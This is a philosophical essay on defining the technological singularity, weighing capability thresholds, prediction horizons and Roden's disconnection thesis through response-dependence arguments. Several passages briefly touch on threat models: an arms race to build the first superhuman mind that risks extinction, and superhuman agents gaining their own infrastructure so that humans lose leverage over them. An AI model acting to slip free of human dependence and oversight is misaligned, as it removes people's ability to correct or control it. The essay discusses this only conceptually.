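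## Is a definition that depends on the observer a good one?

It can be, if it specifies who the observer is and what that observer should be able to foresee or understand. A definition is a choice about how to use a word, so nobody can prove it false, but people can check how well it works. Four tests suit a word that people mainly use to forecast an event:

- Date: with a complete record of what happened, people could use the definition to date the singularity, or to explain why there was none.
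- Risk: a forecast that relies on the definition can turn out wrong.
- Neutrality: the wording leaves disputed facts open.
- Relevance: the event makes a difference to what somebody should do.

If the singularity is "the era that we're in", as Hassabis put it, nobody who announces it can be wrong. Defining it as the creation of machines that nobody can understand isn't neutral, because a critic who expects superhuman machines but thinks people will understand them would have to deny that there will be a singularity. The first day on which a computer performs 10²⁰ operations a second passes every test except relevance, since hardly anyone would plan differently because of it.

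| | Date | Risk | Neutrality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded progress | Passes | Only if the forecast includes a date | Only if the quantity has a natural unit | Weak |
| Capability threshold | Passes, given a list of tasks and a human standard | Passes, given the same list | Mostly passes | Depends on the tasks |
| Prediction horizon | Fails without a named observer | Fails without a named observer and a measure | Passes on its own | Strong |

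Unbounded progress passes the date test, though it often yields no date. A finite-time singularity has a date, but exponential growth doesn't, because every stretch of its curve has the same shape. Whether the claim risks being refuted depends on the forecaster. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave a date for doomsday, and population figures refuted it, but someone who claims only that progress has no ceiling can dismiss any slowdown as temporary. Whether the definition is neutral depends on the scale used to measure progress. Hutter's chess program became infinitely intelligent on one scale and only perfect on another, so the choice of scale determined whether there was a singularity.

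The main weakness of this definition is its lack of relevance. Suppose that in one world technology follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity in exactly thirty years. In a second world, it follows the same curve until it reaches a million times its present level, then stops growing. The two worlds are identical until about sixteen minutes before the thirty years are up, so nobody's plans before then need to depend on whether the curve reaches infinity. The growth that both worlds share matters a great deal, but it is finite.

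Once someone specifies the tasks and the human standard, a capability threshold has a date, and a forecast of that date can be wrong. The definition doesn't depend on whether progress speeds up or whether people can follow it. It does have to specify whether companies count as agents, which determines whether Sullivan is right that superhuman agents already exist. The threshold's relevance depends on the tasks, since a machine that designed AI better than any human would change what governments should do, but one that only told better jokes probably wouldn't.

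Defining the singularity by a prediction horizon works poorly for questions of date and risk because nobody has specified whose predictions count. The definition is neutral about causes, since a long war could make the future as hard to foresee as superhuman machines would, unless it is combined with superhuman intelligence, as in Vinge's two-point summary. Its strength is its relevance to decisions. For example, a pension fund that could predict nothing about the world after 2050 should avoid investments that pay off only in 2060 and keep its money easy to move.

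### Horizons and colours

Ordinary horizons also depend on the observer and are still useful. For someone whose eyes are h metres above the sea, the horizon is about √(2Rh) metres away, where R is the Earth's radius in metres. A sailor whose eyes are 2 metres up can see about 5 kilometres, and a lookout 30 metres up can see nearly 20. A buoy 10 kilometres away is therefore beyond the sailor's horizon but not the lookout's. This gives them no reason to disagree, because each can work out what the other can see. Either of them could still be wrong about how far away a horizon is.

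Philosophers call a property response-dependent if having it means being disposed to produce a certain response in a certain kind of observer. Colour is the usual example. *Response-Dependence* (Yates 2008) defines a thing as red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. A ripe tomato in a dark cupboard is still red, because it would look red to someone who saw it in daylight. Yates calls this a "qualified realism". The tomato really has the disposition, which is not obviously less real than the tendency of like charges to repel each other.

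Good observers judge correctly which things are red and which are square. In the philosopher Crispin Wright's view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains, their judgements determine what is red but only track what is square, because measurements of the sides and angles override what people see.

A capability threshold is like shape in that observers can all be wrong about it. If experts believe that a machine is better than any mathematician and it then fails to solve the test problems, the test results override their opinion. A survey question about when most experts will agree that AGI exists makes AGI more like colour, since the answer depends on their agreement.

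A prediction horizon depends on the observer's abilities rather than their opinions. Someone who feels certain about their predictions for 2040 but gets them all wrong has a short horizon, and others can show this by checking the predictions against what happened.

### A different singularity for everyone

The most serious objection to such a definition is that the date of the singularity then depends on the observer. Colour words work without anyone naming the observer because most people's eyes are alike. Foresight and understanding vary much more, so there is no standard observer. If any observer will do, the singularity is always in the future for some people, as Lorrey argued, and long past for others. Someone who announced that it had happened could never be wrong, because the announcement would always be true for some observer.

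A definition that depends on the observer could also make genuine disagreements disappear. Yates describes a similar argument by the philosopher Sean Holland about moral words. Suppose people on Earth call an act good only if someone does it out of duty, while people on Twin Earth call it good only if it has good consequences. If "good" refers to whatever the speaker's own community is disposed to approve of, the two communities don't contradict each other when one calls an act good and the other denies it, because they are using two different words that sound the same. Likewise, an upgraded agent who says there was no singularity and an unmodified human who says it happened in 2035 could both be right.

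Holland treats this as a defect in a theory of morality, because the two communities do seem to disagree about something. It is less of a problem for a definition of the singularity as a horizon, because once the agent and the human have each said whose foresight they mean, they can agree on every fact, as the sailor and the lookout can.

Yates also describes the philosopher Peter Railton's comparison of "good" with "bitter" and "sweet". People accept that a food can be bitter for one person and sweet for another, so Railton would speak of what is good for a particular population. We could likewise speak of a singularity for mathematicians or for voters. This removes the confusion, but then nobody can ask whether *the* singularity has happened.

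### Naming the observer

The other solution is to choose one observer and keep to it. Philosophers do this for colour by adding the word "actual". Suppose surgeons rewired everybody's vision overnight so that grass looked red and ripe tomatoes looked green. If red things are those that look red to normal people at the time, the grass has become red without changing. If red things are those that look red to people with actual, present-day vision, the grass is still green and only looks red. Yates does not object to the first description, but many philosophers prefer the second.

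Upgrading everybody's mind would present a similar choice. The horizon might never arrive if the observer is whoever counts as a normal human at the time, but it could arrive if the observer is an unmodified human, even if no unmodified humans were left.

*Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995), a paper about moral wrongness, makes clear that a response-dependent account must specify which beings respond, under what conditions, and how. Likewise, a definition of the singularity as a prediction horizon must specify a domain and a measure of success as well as the observer.

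For example, take a panel of 100 people with no implants or other mental enhancements. Every January they give probabilities for 200 events that might happen in the coming year, involving wages, energy use, laws and health. Their Brier score is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability they gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, while someone who puts 90 percent on the right answer nine times out of ten scores 0.09. We could say that the singularity for this panel begins in the first of three consecutive years in which it does no better than a formula that only repeats past frequencies.

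This definition passes the tests of date, risk and neutrality, but its relevance depends on the questions the panel is asked. The panel might fail immediately on questions about next year's share prices, yet never fail on whether people will still love their families. The questions should therefore cover subjects that matter and that people can forecast reasonably well today.

The organisers would also have to decide whether the panel may consult an AI. The panel might predict well with an AI's help but understand very little. Unaided predictions would show how far ahead people can predict on their own, but would be a weaker guide to how well they could plan in practice.

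In his account of colour, Wright rules out "whatever-it-takes" conditions, such as defining a good observer as anyone who gets colours right, because they make it true by definition that good observers get colours right. For the same reason, "unmodified" has to mean something like "without implants". If it meant "unable to keep up", it would be true by definition that unmodified humans can't keep up.

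Understanding is harder to measure than prediction, because examiners can find out whether people are able to understand a machine's work only by giving them explanations and time to study, which changes what they understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar puzzle about a red chameleon sitting on a green carpet in the dark. Someone has to turn on the light to judge its colour properly, but the chameleon then turns green.

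Wright handles the chameleon by asking about its colour only when the light is on. Examiners could likewise fix the amount of study in advance. Vinge gave Twain a day or two to understand 1997. In that time, most people today would fail to understand much of modern physics, so the singularity would already have happened. With ten years of study, many of them might understand it. Any particular amount of study is somewhat arbitrary, as a voting age is, but people who choose different amounts can see why they get different dates.

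### Why Vinge kept the word

In a post that Finney and colleagues reprint, Vinge accepted "horizon" as the better word for anyone who became more than human, but he had two reasons for continuing to say "singularity". The first was the size of the change. "Horizon" reminded him of earlier technological horizons, which people had crossed because human minds are flexible. He thought the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human.

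This is a forecast, and a neutral name would not assume it. The size of the change also depends partly on the observer, since Vinge allowed that augmented participants might cope with it easily.

His second reason was that "horizon" suggests the same person exists before and after the change. He compared the change to the development of a four-cell embryo into a child. Someone could argue that the child is just an enhanced embryo, and the child certainly includes the embryo, but Vinge thought the change was too great for the horizon metaphor. He did see one advantage in the metaphor, since it implies that change continues.

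This second reason is stronger, because upgraded people escape the singularity only if they are still the same people afterwards.

But an embryo has no memories or plans to pass on to the child. An adult who gained new abilities over many years could remember their earlier life and keep promises they made then. A closer comparison might be a four-year-old who grows up. The four-year-old can't foresee most of adult life, yet we normally say the adult is the same person.

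Vinge's other comparison is harder to answer. Engineers were designing distributed computer systems whose processes could easily change their boundaries, and he imagined such processes with human-level minds or better. In a 1996 essay attached to his replies, he describes minds that combine into a very large one to work on a difficult problem and later split into smaller ones, some perhaps of human size. He compares them with companies, which merge and divide, and with bacteria, which pass genes to one another. If you and nine other people merged and then split into seven, all seven might remember being each of the original ten, so memory would not show which of them, if any, was you.

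Slowing the change might not preserve a person's identity either. Vinge could imagine living for ten thousand years, but thought he would have to become something much greater to live for a billion.

Chislenko advised people to think of themselves as processes. He expected the future to belong to "teleological threads", chains of systems that create one another to serve a sequence of purposes. On this view, the embryo and the child are stages of one process, and a person who merges with others is like a river that joins another river.

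A process can include too much. A parent and child belong to one process, and so do programmers and the machines that replace them. If belonging to the same process were enough for survival, humanity would count as surviving even if it went extinct, as long as it had built the machines that replaced it. Chislenko would need to say which connections preserve what people care about in themselves. His advice may make change less frightening, but people can't use it to determine whether a particular upgrade would kill them.

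If the observer is fixed, the date of the singularity at least doesn't depend on this dispute. The panel of unmodified people reaches its horizon in the same year whether the upgraded people are still the same people or have been replaced by new ones.

### Should unpredictability be part of the definition?

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability a defining feature of the singularity. He said that this tends to create "a mental block", and that anyone convinced the singularity was unpredictable would have no reason to try to make it go well.

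Suppose a government can fund a project that it expects to raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent. The project is worth funding if a good outcome is worth more than 100 times the project's cost. But if nobody can know anything about the project's effects, the government has no more reason to expect it to raise the chance to 51 percent than to lower it to 49. To have a reason to act, the government needs some evidence that one choice is better than another, but it doesn't need to predict the future in detail.

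Vinge replied, in a post that Finney and colleagues reprint, that he speculated about superhumans anyway, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so". He used scenarios to look for warning signs and for the safest strategies.

One of Vinge's scenarios is an arms race between two countries, each convinced that whoever builds a superhuman mind first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology until, in the final hours, both take enormous risks. Vinge thought this might cause human extinction. Anyone who takes the scenario seriously has a reason to prevent such a race, and therefore to try to influence how the singularity comes about.

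Vinge's practice was sensible, but it supports Bostrom's view. If some routes to superhuman intelligence are more dangerous than others, and people can tell which, the future is at least partly predictable. It would be clearer to define the singularity as the arrival of superhuman agents, and to treat the claim that people can't predict what follows as a separate hypothesis. People could then look for evidence against that hypothesis without denying that a singularity would happen.

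### Whose viewpoint should count?

A forecast is useful only to someone who can still act on it, which is a good reason to use the horizon of people making decisions now. Vinge's planning categories fit this approach, since his null case covers both a future without a singularity and one in which nobody recognises it. The two futures might be very different, but people can't plan for them differently without being able to tell them apart.

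Decision-makers are a narrow group, however. The staff of an AI company may understand their systems long after everyone else has lost track of them. If the public's horizon arrives first, voters and courts will be unable to check decisions that the company's staff still understand. The definition therefore needs a separate horizon for people who remain unmodified, based on their education and access to information. These people may also lose their jobs or their influence. Vinge warned that if progress began to serve something other than people, any argument about its economic return would have to consider "just who (or what) is getting the economic return."

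Those who exist after the singularity can't date it for people today. They will have their own horizon, and nobody now knows where it will be. But their interests matter, and present-day values may be a poor guide to those interests. Railton's example, as Yates tells it, concerns a future in which people reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. Ed shares a taxi with Bill and Ethan. Ed was cloned from Ethan, but neither Ed nor Ethan knows this. A conversation with Bill would be more fulfilling for Ed. People today might think it better for Ed to talk to his relative, but Ed wouldn't.

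We can date a horizon by when unmodified humans lose their foresight without implying that their way of life is better or judging the lives beyond it by their preferences. Yates discusses the worry that it is chauvinistic to tie moral values to our own responses if others have good reasons for different ones, but that worry is about deciding what is valuable.

### Roden's disconnection thesis

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) offers a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's foresight. He starts from the "Wide Human", the worldwide network of people together with their languages, institutions and machines. The network includes anything that both depends on it to keep functioning and contributes to it, such as domesticated animals, mobile phones and even toothbrushes.

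"Descendants" is also meant widely here, covering anything that results from a technically mediated process that some part of the network caused, and anything that comes from those results in turn. Both an AI and a child with edited genes can therefore be descendants. A descendant is posthuman if it has left the network as a result of technical alteration, or if it descends from something that did. To leave, it must be able to function and reproduce independently.

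This definition doesn't require posthumans to be better or more intelligent than people. Roden imagines beings that communicate without language and so lose the ability to form beliefs that a sentence could express, but gain abilities for which we have no concepts. These beings and humans might be unable to take part in each other's societies. The change would be hard to call an enhancement, but it could still separate them from humans.

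Whether posthumans are independent of humans is a matter of fact that both could check, and it matters for decisions. Benford expected people to keep some leverage over superhumans who needed them. Vinge replied that such beings would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure. In Roden's terms, they would then have disconnected. A machine that surpassed every human but still needed people to run its power stations would have crossed a capability threshold without disconnecting.

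The definition has weaknesses too. Disconnection can happen gradually, so it may have no exact date. The definition may also be too broad. If a genetic modification allowed a crop to spread and reproduce in the wild, the plants would seem to meet Roden's conditions, though hardly anyone would call them posthuman. Roden thinks beings with less than human abilities are unlikely to disconnect, but he doesn't rule it out.

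Roden's larger problem is how to evaluate posthuman lives before they exist. People have a duty to consider the results of their technology, which he calls accounting. If the results are radically alien minds, accounting may be impossible. The alternative is to ignore or discount posthumans, which he considers irresponsible when so much is at stake.

He does not think posthumans would be impossible to understand in principle, since the technology that produced them might also produce intermediaries who could think in both human and posthuman ways. But he argues that important features of a disconnection are likely to emerge only as it happens, so nobody could work them out beforehand. He gives the example of the nineteenth-century logicians whose work later shaped programming languages, with effects on the world that nobody at the time could have predicted.

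Roden concludes that anyone who wants to evaluate posthumans has an interest in creating them or becoming one. In an earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, he goes further and derives "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration". He introduces "disconnection" there as the possibility that humans can't understand posthuman lives or measure their value, and only later describes it as splitting off from the network. The published definition relies on the split alone, so it no longer depends on what humans can understand.

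The obvious objection to working towards posthumans is that a disconnection could be disastrous. Roden replies that a precautionary rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid nearly everything, including the decision to give a technology up. A more moderate rule would require reasonable evidence of harm before forbidding a technology, but he thinks this evidence will appear only when a disconnection is already close. He therefore thinks that working towards posthumans is compatible with moderate precaution.

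This doesn't show that people should go ahead. Information helps people decide only if it arrives while they can still change course, and a disconnection might be impossible to reverse. Roden's case is more convincing for small steps, such as reversibly altering one ability in a few volunteers. People could learn from each step before deciding on the next.

People can also judge some outcomes without knowing what posthuman lives are like. Roden discusses Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which automated trading programs make humans economically redundant and grind up inhabited planets for more productive uses. He points out that Stross can stipulate that this is terrible, but in reality we might be unable to judge whether the new form of life was worth having. Even so, the people on those planets could still know that they were about to lose their homes and their lives.
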